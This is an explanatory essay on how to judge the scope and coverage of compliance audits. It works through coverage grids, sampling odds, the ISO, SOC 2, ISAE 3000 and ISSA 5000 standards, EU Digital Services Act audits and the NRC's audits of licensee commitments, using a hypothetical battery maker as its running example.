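The battery maker could correctly announce that its audit covered 79% of its commitments, but that figure includes every commitment the auditor did any work on, however little. An audit is also limited to particular products, legal entities and periods, and to a certain depth, and these limits can reduce the coverage considerably.

The auditor tested 33 commitments in operation, on three of the firm's four products, and for nine of the twelve months. Take one cell of the grid to be one commitment, for one product, in one month:

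all cells = 56 × 4 × 12 = 2,688

tested cells = 33 × 3 × 9 = 891

coverage = 891 / 2,688 ≈ 33%

The auditor tested 59% of the commitments in operation, 75% of the products and 75% of the months. No single gap looks terrible, but together they leave two-thirds of the grid of commitments, products and months untested.

The ratio can overstate or understate coverage. Some of the 2,688 cells are impossible to fill. The grid counts rows 18 and 19 as if both fire promises had applied all year, although one replaced the other on 1 April. If the untested product went on sale only in April, no commitment could be tested for it in nine of the twelve months. Removing those months leaves 56 × 39 = 2,184 cells and raises coverage to 41% without any more testing.

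A finer grid lowers the share of cells tested. Suppose the firm makes every product at two plants, each run by a separate legal entity, and the auditor visited only one. Adding the plants to the grid doubles the number of cells to 5,376, of which the auditor tested 891, or 17%. The ratio therefore means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing two audits on the same grid, or the same firm's audits from year to year.

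Empty cells in the grid also differ in importance. Results for three products are good evidence about the fourth if the same workers and machines make all four, but they may be weak evidence if the fourth uses a new kind of battery cell from a new supplier. The same applies to missing months. PCAOB advises auditors, ideally, to use a selection method that can pick items from the whole period. The battery auditor stopped at the end of March, so the grid is blank for April to June, when a change of supplier could have caused problems.

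### Weighting by severity

An auditor might give the promise to report fires a higher weight than the promise to answer complaints because it matters more. Suppose 6 of the 56 commitments protect people from fire or injury, 20 prevent serious faults and 30 prevent inconvenience, with weights of 10, 3 and 1 for each commitment in the respective groups. The total weight is 60 + 60 + 30 = 150.

Two audits can each test 33 commitments in operation, or 59%, and still get very different weighted scores. Auditor A tests 5 severe commitments, 14 serious ones and 14 minor ones, and scores 106 out of 150, or 71%. Auditor B tests no severe commitments, 5 serious ones and 28 minor ones, and scores 43, or 29%.

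But the scores depend on the weights chosen. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, Auditor A scores 65% and Auditor B scores 43%. Auditor B's score looks mediocre rather than alarming, even though its audit ignored every promise about fire and injury. A firm that sets its own weights could also decide that whatever the auditor skipped was minor. At the least, someone other than the firm should set the weights before anyone knows which commitments the auditor tested.

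A short list of severe commitments is safer than a weighted score, in which many well-tested minor commitments could make up for a missing severe one. Under the PCAOB's standard, financial auditors should examine every item for which accepting some risk of sampling error isn't justified. Similarly, the reader can name the six severe commitments, look for a test of each one for every product and month, and list any gaps individually. The plain ratio is enough for the other fifty.

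### Sampling within a commitment

Even a filled cell may represent only part of the work needed. Suppose five controls support the promise to test every cell:

- a scanner logs each delivery
- a machine tests the cells
- a gate keeps untested cells off the production line
- a technician calibrates the machine each month
- a clerk compares the number of cells bought with the number tested

The gate, one of the five controls, has stopped working. The auditor picks two of the five at random and tests them well enough to notice any failure. Four of the ten possible pairs include the gate, so the auditor has a 40% chance of finding the fault. In the other 60% of cases, the matrix records a test in operation that found no problems. Testing three controls would raise the chance of finding the fault to 60%, and only testing all five would make it certain.

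This calculation holds only if the auditor chooses the controls at random. AUASB requires that every item have a chance of selection. If the auditor always picks the two controls with the tidiest paperwork, the chance of finding a broken gate may be zero. An auditor may have good reasons to choose particular items, such as suspicious ones, but PCAOB warns that those results can't be projected to the rest. Auditors who return each year can also rotate, testing two controls in the first year, two others in the second and the last in the third. They would then reach the gate within three years, whereas picking a random pair each year would leave about a 22% chance of missing it in all three.

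Sometimes a promise holds only if several controls all work. The PCAOB tells auditors to treat such a combination as a single procedure. If the scanner, the machine and the gate are all necessary and an auditor has tested only the first two, the matrix should show the procedure as partly covered.

The auditor usually samples again within each control, because a year of test records is too much to read. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who can tolerate a failure rate of up to 5% checks 60 items and finds no failures. The auditor may then conclude that the risk of the true rate being above 5% is acceptably low. If exactly 5% of the records were faulty, a random sample of 60 would contain no faulty ones only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). A sample of 20 would contain none about 36% of the time.

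A tolerable rate of 5% fits poorly with a promise about "every" cell. If the firm buys a million cells a year, tens of thousands could be untested even when a sample of 60 shows no exceptions, and a single untested cell breaks the promise as written. The auditor's report should give the sample size and the tolerable rate, so that readers don't take "no exceptions" to mean that every cell was tested. If all the records are on a computer, the auditor may be able to match every serial number on the invoices to a test result instead of sampling. If fires are few, the auditor can check every fire in the warranty claims, insurers' letters and fire brigade records against the firm's public reports.

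## Judging what was left out and how the report says so

The battery maker's coverage matrix has twelve rows with no test. These gaps don't necessarily make the audit a bad one, since a promise may concern a plant that hasn't opened yet or be too vague for any auditor to check. The reader needs to find out whether each omission was justified and whether the auditor disclosed it. Auditing standards differ a lot in what they let a firm leave out.

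### What a firm may leave out

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, a firm first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. High Table's *ISO27001:2022 Clause 4.3 Determining The Scope Of The Information Security Management System* reproduces the rule. The firm must put the scope in writing after considering, among other things, the requirements of customers and other interested parties, and how its work depends on other organizations. Because the firm only has to consider these factors, it can still limit the certificate to one office.

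Within that scope, the firm compares its security measures with the 93 controls in an annex to the standard. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, where it must justify every control it excludes. Some firms publish theirs. Visma Verzuim's *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023) names one legal entity, its online software products and activities such as hosting and support. The company states whether each control applies, why, and the control's current status.

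This is a good model for disclosing exclusions, but the catalogue comes from ISO, not from the firm's own promises. A firm could apply all 93 controls without anyone checking its promise to tell customers about a data breach within 24 hours. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, certified firms had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, so a certificate for the 2013 edition is out of date.

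ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, has a stricter test. Under the 2015 edition, a firm may declare a requirement "not applicable" only if it gives a reason and the omission doesn't affect its ability or responsibility to supply products that meet their requirements and to improve customer satisfaction. A battery maker that builds packs entirely to its customers' drawings could leave out the design requirements, but one that designs its own packs couldn't, because a design error can start a fire. The reader can apply the same test to an empty row by asking whether a failure there could make the product worse. However, the firm chooses which products and sites to certify.

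ISO has replaced that edition. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes the new one as keeping the core framework, and LRQA, a certification body, expects firms to have until about September 2029 to switch. Readers will therefore see certificates for both editions for some time, and should use the wording of the edition named on the certificate.

Firms have more freedom under SOC 2. Its criteria, set by American accountants, cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Almost every SOC 2 report includes security, but the firm decides whether to add the others and doesn't have to explain its choice. A cloud company that promises customers 99.9% uptime can leave out availability and still receive a clean report.

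A SOC 2 report can also leave out subcontractors. Suppose the battery maker has an app that warns owners when a pack overheats, and the app runs on another company's servers. Under the "carve-out" method, the report names the hosting company, describes its service and lists the controls it is assumed to have, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests them too, which requires the hosting company's cooperation. A reader who sees a carve-out should get the hosting company's own report and check that it covers the assumed controls for the same months. Otherwise, the warning could fail because of a control that neither auditor tested.

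### When a narrow scope misleads

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires criteria that are complete for the report's intended users, though it has no catalogue of controls. If those users are battery owners, the criteria would presumably need to cover fires. The standard also treats criteria designed for a particular engagement as unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads the intended users.

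The engagement must also have a "rational purpose". To judge this, the auditor may consider who chose the criteria, how much room for bias they had, and whether the report is likely to reach people other than its intended users. If the battery maker chose which promises to audit and plans to advertise the result, the auditor should be wary.

Some promises are too vague to audit. Under ISAE 3000, different auditors applying the same criteria should get reasonably consistent results, which they couldn't do with "we respond promptly". The auditor can report on the promises that have suitable criteria, but may need to make clear that the report doesn't cover all of the firm's promises.

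The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Guidance on Applying ISAE 3000 (Revised)* covers firms that choose which parts of a sustainability report or similar document to have audited. Auditors don't have to follow it. According to the guidance, selecting only the parts that are easier to check, or that show the firm in a favourable light, "would generally not be appropriate".

One of the IAASB's examples is a water company that reports on customer satisfaction, leaks, drinking water and other matters. Customers have complained about the drinking water, and a regulator is investigating how the company treats and samples its wastewater. The company asks for an audit of only its drinking water and wastewater figures, the two areas that have drawn complaints or an investigation. The IAASB considers that this narrow scope may have a rational purpose, because the company wants to improve the areas under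 scrutiny and those likely to interest readers most.

In another example, a mining company reports how well it meets the United Nations' development goals but leaves out three of them, including "Life Below Water". The company doesn't have to report on every goal, but an auditor who knows that its processes could be contaminating watercourses can ask why that one is missing. If the company reports only the goals on which it has done well, its criteria may not be neutral.

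The guidance also describes a company that doesn't want to report on a new mine that is too small to matter in its figures but affects a fragile ecosystem and a dwindling indigenous population. The auditor concludes that leaving the mine out could mislead readers and would refuse the job unless the company changed its report. By the same reasoning, the battery maker couldn't justify leaving out fires just because there were only three.

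A newer standard, ISSA 5000, covers audits of sustainability information. *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2025) allows an audit to cover all or only part of a firm's sustainability information, and requires the auditor to identify the part covered. The standard takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, although auditors may use it earlier. From then on, ISAE 3000 will no longer apply internationally to sustainability information (IAASB, 2025). If the battery maker includes its fire record in a sustainability report for 2027, its auditor will need to follow ISSA 5000 to claim compliance with the international standards.

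In a paper on the draft of ISSA 5000, the AUASB explained that the auditor has to judge both what the firm reports and how much of it the audit covers. Judging both is useful because a firm can keep a bad result, such as a fire, out of the audit either by leaving it out of the report or by reporting it and telling the auditor to look only at the other pages.

Suppose the battery maker explains its twelve empty rows. Three promises concern a plant that opens next year, three use undefined words such as "promptly", and four are minor promises that the auditor will test next year. The remaining two are the promise to report fires within thirty days and the ninety-day promise that replaced it on 1 April 2026. The firm left both out because collecting the records would take too long. The first ten are reasonable omissions if the report lists them. The excuse for leaving out the two fire promises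 is poor, because a firm that can't easily find the records of its fires can hardly know whether it reports them on time.

### When the auditor can't get the evidence

Suppose the plant manager refuses to hand over the log of line stoppages. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor first looks for another way to test the promise, such as the electronic record from the stop buttons. If that gives enough evidence, there is no scope limitation. If it doesn't, the conclusion depends on how much the missing evidence could matter.

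| | Material, but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |
| The auditor found that the firm's claims were wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |

In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the firm's claims "except for" a particular matter, such as the promise about stopping the line. An effect is pervasive if it isn't confined to particular parts of the subject, involves a substantial proportion of the subject, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding. If the manager of a plant that makes half the firm's batteries refused to provide any records, the auditor would probably have to disclaim, which means giving no conclusion. The auditor gives an adverse conclusion when the evidence is available and shows that the firm's claims are wrong.

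The auditor may also withdraw where the law allows it. That protects the auditor's reputation but can leave the public with no report. Outsiders may notice only that an annual report didn't appear or that the firm has a new auditor, and they should ask why.

A firm might try to avoid a qualified conclusion by changing the terms of the audit while it is under way. ISAE 3000 forbids the auditor to agree to this without a reasonable justification. Missing evidence doesn't justify switching from reasonable to limited assurance. Even when a change is justified, the auditor can't ignore evidence already collected.

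Sometimes evidence is missing because a supplier has it. According to XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, such difficulties don't reduce the auditor's duty under ISSA 5000 to get enough evidence, and may lead to more modified conclusions. An auditor who tries to examine something difficult may therefore issue a qualified report, when agreeing to leave it out could have led to a clean one.

An auditor can give an unqualified conclusion even when the firm admits a breach. Suppose the firm states, "We kept all our commitments except the recall deadline, which we missed twice", and the contract requires the auditor to judge whether that statement is accurate. If it is, the auditor gives an unqualified conclusion and points to the missed deadlines in a separate "Emphasis of Matter" paragraph, so anyone who reads only the conclusion will not learn about them.

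### Findings without an opinion

An accountant who performs agreed-upon procedures reports findings and gives no opinion. The accounting firm Mazars did this for the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2022. For the battery maker, the accountant might compare the date of each fire on the firm's list with the date the firm publicly reported it. The finding could be that the firm reported all twelve fires within thirty days.

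An auditor giving an opinion on the fire promise would also need evidence that the firm's list of fires was complete. The accountant here only has to carry out the agreed step correctly, so the finding would be true even if the firm had left eight fires off the list.

Such a report can still help a reader with a coverage matrix, because it describes each step exactly. She can put the comparison of dates in the row for the fire promise and note that nobody looked for unlisted fires. But she has to judge for herself whether the steps were sufficient, which most customers can't do. It is misleading for a firm to call such a report an audit opinion or "assurance".

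### Should the audit cover only the most serious risks?

Auditors have a good argument for leaving some promises out, because their time is limited. An hour spent checking how quickly the firm answers complaints can't be spent on fire risks. Gomez and colleagues' risk-based plan follows this reasoning. An auditor who checks six promises properly may find more than one who checks 56 superficially.

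On the other hand, the firm chose to publish most of its commitments, presumably because it expected customers to believe them, and many customers will assume that a "safety audit" checked them. A ranking by risk can also undervalue promises to disclose information. A promise to report fires within thirty days may rank low because the battery has already burnt, but those reports are how other owners learn that their own batteries may be dangerous.

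An auditor may be able to check the severe commitments in depth and still cover the rest. Suppose the auditor has time to read 1,120 records, or 20 for each of the 56 commitments. If the firm breaks a commitment in 5% of cases, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including a breach. The auditor could instead read 60 records for each of the six severe commitments and 15 for each of the other fifty, or 1,110 in all. The chance of finding a breach would rise to 95% for the severe commitments and fall to 54% for the others. Dropping the other fifty would allow about 186 records for each severe commitment, but this could raise the 95% chance by at most five percentage points.

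The calculation changes if each commitment takes a lot of preparation. The auditor may have to learn how a process works, travel to a plant or build a technical test. If that takes as long as reading 15 records, preparing to test all 56 commitments takes as long as reading 840 of the 1,120 records, which leaves time for five records per commitment and only a 23% chance of finding a breach. If the auditor tested only the 6 severe and 20 serious commitments, there would be time for 28 records each and the chance would be 76%. The case for a narrow audit is therefore strongest when tests take a long time to set up, and weak for promises that anyone can check in minutes, such as publishing results each quarter.

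The auditor can reasonably test riskier commitments more deeply. But for every commitment, the report should either describe the test or state that there wasn't one. Customers can still use an audit that tested only 26 of 56 commitments if the report identifies the 30 it didn't test.

### Rotation and other compromises

An auditor could test the six severe commitments every year and the other fifty once every three years, in groups of 17, 17 and 16. Most audits would then cover 23 of the 56 commitments, or 41%. Random selection would leave gaps, as it does with the controls behind a single promise. If the auditor chose 17 of the fifty at random each year, an average of about fourteen would go untested over three years.

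Under rotation, a breach that begins just after a test could continue for almost three years before the auditor tests that commitment again. A firm that knows the timetable can also fix problems just before each test. The auditor can reduce this problem by keeping the order secret and retesting a few commitments from earlier years without warning. Readers also can't conclude from three annual reports together that the firm kept all 56 commitments in any one year.

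The IAASB's guidance allows for a "rolling program" of this kind, and for a scope that grows each year while a firm improves its records. It warns that a changing scope may make it harder to compare one year with the next. A growing scope is reasonable if the firm has only recently begun to keep proper records. A firm that gives poor records as the reason for a limited scope three years in a row is probably not trying very hard to improve its records.

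Either way, the firm should publish a list of what the auditor didn't examine. Part of it might look like this:

| No. | Commitment | Last tested | Why not this year | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | "We replace faulty chargers within a week" | 2024–25 | Rotation | By 2027–28 |
| 31 | "We respond promptly to questions about recalls" | Never | "Promptly" has no definition | Once the firm defines it |
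| 18 | "We will report every battery fire to the public within thirty days" (in force until 31 March 2026) | Never | Records not ready | No date |
| 19 | "We will report every battery fire to the public within ninety days" (in force from 1 April 2026) | Never | Records not ready | No date |

Few firms would want to publish the rows about fires, because a journalist would ask about them the same day. The firm might decide it was easier to have both promises audited.

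Another compromise is to give limited assurance on every commitment and reasonable assurance on the severe ones. Accountants already have a model for this. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) contain eight sample reports for ISSA 5000. According to Finance Director Europe's *IAASB publishes new ISSA 5000 reports*, they include one that combines the two levels and one that covers only selected areas. This approach leaves no commitment unchecked, but the limited work has to meaningfully increase readers' confidence. One telephone call about each of fifty promises probably wouldn't do that.

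### How to read a report

A reader with the register beside her can check most reports in under an hour. She should start with the report, because a logo or a sentence on a website isn't enough. ISAE 3000 doesn't allow an auditor to report through a symbol alone, and it requires a written report to be readily available wherever the symbol appears.

1. Find the scope paragraph, usually near the beginning, and mark every commitment it includes in the register. If it refers to "selected information", find out who selected it.
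2. Find the criteria. They may be the firm's published promises, a standard such as ISO 9001, or rules that the firm wrote for the audit. If the firm rewrote a promise as a criterion, compare the two wordings.
3. Write down the legal entities, sites and products. The name of a parent company on the cover doesn't mean that the auditor visited its subsidiaries.
4. Write down the dates. A report "as of 30 June" covers one day, and no report on past conduct shows that the firm will keep its promises next year.
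5. Look for exclusions, including subcontractors, optional categories and anything the auditor assumes customers will do themselves. These are often in the description of the firm's systems or in an appendix.
6. Find the level of assurance and the type of conclusion. Read any "Basis for Qualified Conclusion", "Emphasis of Matter" or "Other Matter" paragraph in full. Be careful with vague wording such as "performed by reference to ISAE 3000", which the standard itself warns may mislead.
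7. Read the summary of the work to see whether the auditor tested what staff did or only read procedures and asked questions.

She can then compare her notes with the firm's announcement, which the auditor may not have checked. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to read the other material in any document that contains their report and to tell the firm about any inconsistencies, but the rule doesn't cover a separate press release.

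Suppose the battery maker announces: "Independent auditors have verified that our batteries meet all our safety and quality commitments." The auditor in fact gave limited assurance, and the matrix shows what the work covered. An accurate announcement would be:

> "Our auditor examined 44 of the 56 safety and quality commitments we have published. For 33 of them, it tested whether we kept our word, on three of our four products, from July 2025 to March 2026. For the other 11, it checked only the design of our procedures. It gave limited assurance and found nothing to suggest that we had broken these commitments. It did not examine the remaining 12, which include our promise to report battery fires. The full report and a list of those 12 commitments are on our website."

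If the marketing department wants something shorter, it could write: "Our auditor checked 44 of our 56 commitments and found no breaches. It did not check whether we report battery fires."

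## How regulators check the scope of an audit

When a commitments register shows that nobody checked the battery maker's promise to report fires, a customer can't make the firm have it audited, but a regulator sometimes can. European Union law sets the scope of some audits, so the company and its auditor can't negotiate it. The American nuclear regulator itself checks selected commitments that power companies have made to it. Elsewhere, the authorities leave audits to private firms and inspect how those firms work.

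### When the law sets the list

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services on matters such as advertising, recommendations and illegal content. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to have an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the provider has met its duties under the Act and any commitments it has made under the Act's voluntary codes of conduct and crisis protocols.

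The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the provider and the auditor to sign an agreement before the work starts, containing an "exhaustive list" of the obligations and commitments to audit. The auditor must attach this agreement to the report and point out any changes made to it during the audit. Readers can therefore use the list as the left column of the coverage matrix and see whether any item was removed during the audit.

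The provider chooses its own auditor and may divide the work among several, for example if one specializes in algorithms. But it must make sure that together they cover every obligation and commitment at least once a year. This rules out the three-year rotation that the battery maker's auditor might use for minor promises. Each audit period must also begin immediately after the previous one ends, so that no months go unaudited.

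EU Reporter wrote that the first audits of the 19 services the Commission designated in April 2023 were due by the end of August 2024. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, providers must publish the report three months after the audit is complete, and the Commission and other authorities can use the results when supervising them.

### A conclusion for every item

For each item on the list, the auditor must reach one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance. "Positive" means the provider complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the standard the provider set itself. "Negative" means it didn't comply. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, they must explain the circumstances and reasons in the report.

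If the battery maker's 56 commitments were on such a list, the auditor couldn't skip the twelve untested ones, because each would need a conclusion or an explanation. For the two fire promises, the public report would include the firm's statement that collecting the records would take too long. The firm would probably find the records rather than have that excuse made public.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the provider's duties under the Act and a separate one on its voluntary commitments. A single negative conclusion makes the opinion negative, so a provider that met 55 obligations and broke one gets the same opinion as one that broke all 56. This is harsh, but it prevents many minor successes from hiding a serious failure, as they can in a weighted score. The overall opinion therefore shows little about how much went wrong, and readers need the individual conclusions.

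The effect of a missing conclusion is less clear. A fully positive opinion requires a positive conclusion on every item, so one missing conclusion should rule it out. But a "positive with comments" opinion requires only that at least one conclusion is "positive with comments" and none is negative. Read literally, this rule would let an auditor give that opinion after reaching no conclusion on twenty items. The auditor may also decline to give an overall opinion and explain why. Anyone who compares these reports should therefore count positive, positive with comments, negative and missing conclusions separately. Counting missing conclusions as positive would make a provider look better than the evidence allows.

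If a provider has a duty to publish information, the rules also require the auditor to assess whether that information contains a material error or omission that could make it misleading. In the earlier example of the fire promise, the auditor looked only at fires the firm had reported. A similar rule for batteries would oblige the auditor to look for unreported fires.

Even when an audit covers every obligation, its tests may not be demanding. The auditor bases the criteria on information from the provider, including the benchmarks the provider uses to monitor its own compliance. If a platform considers three weeks a reasonable time to answer a complaint, the auditor starts from three weeks. An auditor who thinks this is too slow can say so, but the conclusion may still be "positive with comments". For some duties, the auditor must review adequacy as well as compliance. The Act requires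 very large platforms to reduce certain risks to society, and the auditor must assess whether their measures are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

### Who checks that the list is complete?

The duties in the Act are the same for every provider of a given type, so an outsider can compare the agreed list with the law. Voluntary commitments are harder to check. The provider gives the auditor the text of every code it has signed and a detailed list of its commitments under each. An auditor who relied on that list alone could miss a commitment that the provider forgot to mention. The codes and their signatories are usually public, so it makes sense for the auditor to check the provider's list against them.

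A provider that receives anything less than a positive opinion has to write a follow-up report. The European Commission's template for it includes a yes-or-no question about whether the audit covered all the obligations and commitments that apply to the provider. If the answer is no, the provider must indicate which ones the audit covered. The Act doesn't require a follow-up report after a positive opinion, so a provider whose auditor worked from an incomplete list and found nothing wrong wouldn't have to answer the question.

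The next year's audit is another check, because it must assess whether the provider followed the audit rules in the previous year. It could therefore reveal an omission, though a year late. The same auditor may do both audits, but the report must then explain how the auditor stayed objective about its earlier work.

Even a complete list in the audit agreement contains only duties under the law and commitments under the codes. Suppose the head of a video platform promises in an interview to remove every violent clip within an hour. The auditor would examine the platform's legal duties on illegal content, but the one-hour promise would be on the list only if the platform had also made it under a code. The US Federal Trade Commission can set the scope of a single company's assessment by order, and that assessment can also leave out promises the order doesn't cover.

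A voluntary commitment can enter the scope of an audit, as the EU's code on disinformation did when it became one of the Act's codes of conduct on 1 July 2025. An audit published in late 2025 could leave the code out without breaking the rules if the audit period ended before that date. The 2026 audit has to cover the code for any platform that signed it, because the new audit period starts where the previous one ended. A reader can check a particular report by finding the end date of its audit period and then looking for a separate opinion on the code. The annexes should also include the code and clearly indicate which commitments the platform has taken on.

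### When the regulator picks the commitments

Companies that run commercial nuclear power plants in the US must obey the law and the conditions of their licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They also make what the NRC calls regulatory commitments, which are written statements on the official record that the company will take a specific action. For example, one company promised to keep at least 25,000 gallons of usable fuel for each emergency generator while the NRC temporarily relaxed a rule for it.

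These commitments aren't legally binding, but the NRC expects companies to honour them in good faith. If a company breaks one, the NRC can issue a Notice of Deviation, which asks for an explanation and is milder than a notice that the company broke the law. Many of the battery maker's promises aren't legally binding either, but it made them to the public.

Since 2003, the NRC has required the official responsible for each plant, called a project manager, to audit a sample of these commitments every three years. No private auditor takes part. By February 2010, 65 plants had been through a first audit and 23 through a second.

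In *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011), the NRC's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reported on how well these audits worked. It reviewed all 88 audit reports from January 2004 to February 2009, interviewed 54 NRC staff members and observed three audits.

The project managers looked for commitments in different places. Of the twenty who described their sources, eight searched only the NRC's document system, four used only a list they had made themselves, and five used both. The other three used the document system and commitments the licensee supplied. The NRC's guidance didn't specify which sources to use, so two managers auditing the same plant could have chosen their samples from different lists.

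They also disagreed about how to check a commitment once they had picked it. About half of the project managers said they wouldn't physically inspect whether the company had done what it promised, but every branch chief the Inspector General's team interviewed thought they should. At one plant, the team watched a manager stop after confirming that the company had completed the action. At another, the manager asked for more documents and checked that the company had changed every related procedure. If a coverage matrix recorded both audits as "tested", readers couldn't tell that the second was more thorough.

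### Did the NRC know all the commitments?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no system for tracking commitments, and its project managers couldn't produce a complete list of a plant's commitments without the company's help. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General questioned whether the managers consistently drew their samples from an appropriate or inclusive set.

The Inspector General's team observed three audits, one of which missed every commitment the company had made in a whole year between the plant's first and second audits. When the team pointed this out, the project manager saw no need to add that year to the sample, because the company carried out its own internal audits. Relying on those internal audits defeats much of the purpose of a regulator's check. The European rule that each audit period must start where the last one ended would have prevented the gap.

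In 1979, a company made a commitment that mattered for safety, but it never completed the action. The NRC discovered this during an inspection in 2007, 28 years later, and issued a Notice of Deviation. The Inspector General thought a tracking system would have revealed the failure earlier.

The missing list may have mattered more because NRC staff sometimes relied on commitments when making regulatory decisions. Many staff saw commitments as a minor extra, and some called them a "gentleman's agreement" or the "icing on the cake". Eight of thirty staff members said that the NRC could base a regulatory decision on a commitment, while the other 22 said that it couldn't. In one case, the NRC relied on a company's promise to run a plant at a lower power level than its licence allowed. NRC managers could imagine a safety problem if the company had broken the promise, and one of the agency's lawyers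 later confirmed that the NRC should have changed the licence instead. The Inspector General found two more cases in which staff had relied on a commitment, but didn't search in detail for others.

### What the NRC changed

The Inspector General made five recommendations, and the NRC rewrote its audit instruction in response. The NRC approved the version described here in September 2013 (NRC 2013), and later revisions may differ.

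Project managers now had a list of sources to consult: the company's own list of commitments, its requests to change the licence and the NRC's evaluations of them, its correspondence about three types of NRC notice, and its other letters on the official record. The manager had to choose at least ten commitments from the previous three years, including some that were complete, some still open and some changed or dropped. The company's list had to show both the changes the company had reported to the NRC and those it had decided not to report.

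The manager also had to confirm that every commitment in the sample was in the company's tracking system. Each source can therefore be used to check the other, like lists made by two people who searched the same documents separately.

The new instruction was clearer about how thorough an audit had to be. The manager had to inspect records such as revised procedures and completed work orders, and to distinguish changes that had been made from those that had only been requested. A physical inspection was still optional, so the instruction didn't fully settle the disagreement between project managers and their chiefs. The NRC estimated that an audit would take about 60 hours, including travel.

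Project managers usually left out commitments that a company had made to get its licence renewed, which was reasonable because regional inspectors verified those separately. Inspectors did one such check at a Pennsylvania plant in January 2022 and found no violations of more than minor significance, according to the NRC's *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Unit 1* (2022). An exclusion is much easier to accept when the auditor names the other check than when the only reason given is a lack of time.

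The instruction also told managers to look for what the NRC called "misapplied" commitments, cases where its own staff had relied on a voluntary promise when they needed a legal obligation. Audits from April to December 2012 found none. A later audit of the Limerick plant found six, and the company had carried out all of them.

The NRC didn't build a tracking database because its staff considered it impractical to compile thousands of commitments from every company and look for misapplied ones. They thought a review of the previous three years would find problems faster. In their response, which appears in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2013), they cited the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, where the company had entered more than 36,000 commitments of all kinds in its system and was tracking about 5,300 of them as regulatory commitments. They also noted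 that the misapplied commitments they had found tended to be short-term and were already complete. The Inspector General accepted the changes and closed the last recommendations in November 2013.

The staff's concern about cost was reasonable, but their example also supports a smaller database of open commitments only. Only 77 of the 5,300 regulatory commitments at Grand Gulf were open. If that was typical, the 65 plants that the NRC had audited by 2010 would have had about 5,000 open commitments in total, which would fit in an ordinary spreadsheet. But this database would leave out some of what companies still have to do. Grand Gulf was also tracking about 900 items that required continuing compliance, and a similar number at each plant would have added almost 60,000 rows.

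Without its own list, the NRC could still miss a very old promise. Its managers read the company's list of all open commitments, so they might notice one from 1979 if the company had kept it there. If the company had lost track of it, they probably wouldn't find it in the NRC's records, because they searched only the last three years.

### What a sample of ten can find

A regulator can also use a sample to check the scope of someone else's audit. It draws some commitments at random from the register and checks whether each one appears in the auditor's programme of tests. It doesn't have to test whether the firm kept those commitments.

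The battery maker has 56 commitments in its register, and 12 of them are missing from the audit programme. Suppose the regulator draws ten. The first has a 44 in 56 chance of being in the programme. If it is, the second has a 43 in 55 chance, and so on:

chance that all ten are in the programme = 44/56 × 43/55 × … × 35/47 ≈ 7%

The regulator therefore has about a 93% chance of drawing at least one missing commitment, and on average would draw about two. Looking up ten commitments should take less than a day, so this is a quick way to find out that an audit programme has gaps.

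The calculation assumes that the regulator has the full register. If it asks the firm for a list, the firm may provide one with some of the missing commitments left out:

| List the regulator draws from | Missing commitments on the list | Chance that a sample of ten includes one |
|---|---|---|
| Full register of 56 | 12 | 93% |
| 50 commitments | 6 | 76% |
| 46 commitments | 2 | 39% |
| The 44 in the audit programme | 0 | 0% |

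In the last row, the regulator would find all ten sampled commitments in the programme and might conclude that the scope was complete. Even checking all 44 wouldn't reveal any omissions. Before drawing a sample, the regulator needs to build a register from the firm's published documents, or at least compare the firm's list with some of those documents.

The chance that a sample includes a missing commitment depends much more on the share missing than on the length of the list. If the programme for a list of 5,300 commitments left out the same proportion, 12 in every 56, a sample of ten would still have about a 91% chance of including at least one of the missing commitments. If it left out only 12 of the 5,300, the chance would be about 2%.

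A random sample is also a poor way to find a particular omission. Ten commitments drawn at random have only a 33% chance of including at least one of the battery maker's two fire promises. The regulator would have to draw 38 of the 56 to raise that chance to 90%. A regulator worried about fires should look up the fire promises directly. The regulator can check the six severe commitments every time and draw ten more at random from the other fifty.

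The NRC instructed project managers to choose commitments that involved a variety of systems, engineering disciplines and types of action, and preferably ones it hadn't checked before. This is a sensible way to find different kinds of problems, but the samples aren't random, so the percentages above don't apply to them. Licensees and project managers estimated that each plant had 3 to 10 new commitments a year, or 9 to 30 between audits. A sample of ten might therefore include every new commitment at one plant and only a third of them at another.

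### Inspecting the auditor

Many regulators check a firm's auditors and never look at the firm's commitments themselves. A company that wants an ISO 9001 certificate hires a certification body, which sends auditors to its sites. Assessors from a national accreditation body check the certification body by reading files and sometimes watching an audit.

An assessor who watches an audit can see whether the auditors are competent, spend enough time on site and follow the certification body's procedures. The assessor can also compare the audit with the certificate, and should notice if the certificate names two plants and the auditors visited only one without a good reason. But this comparison checks only the scope that the firm and the certification body agreed on. The battery maker's promise to report fires within thirty days is on its website, where an assessor working from the standard and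 the certificate has little reason to look.

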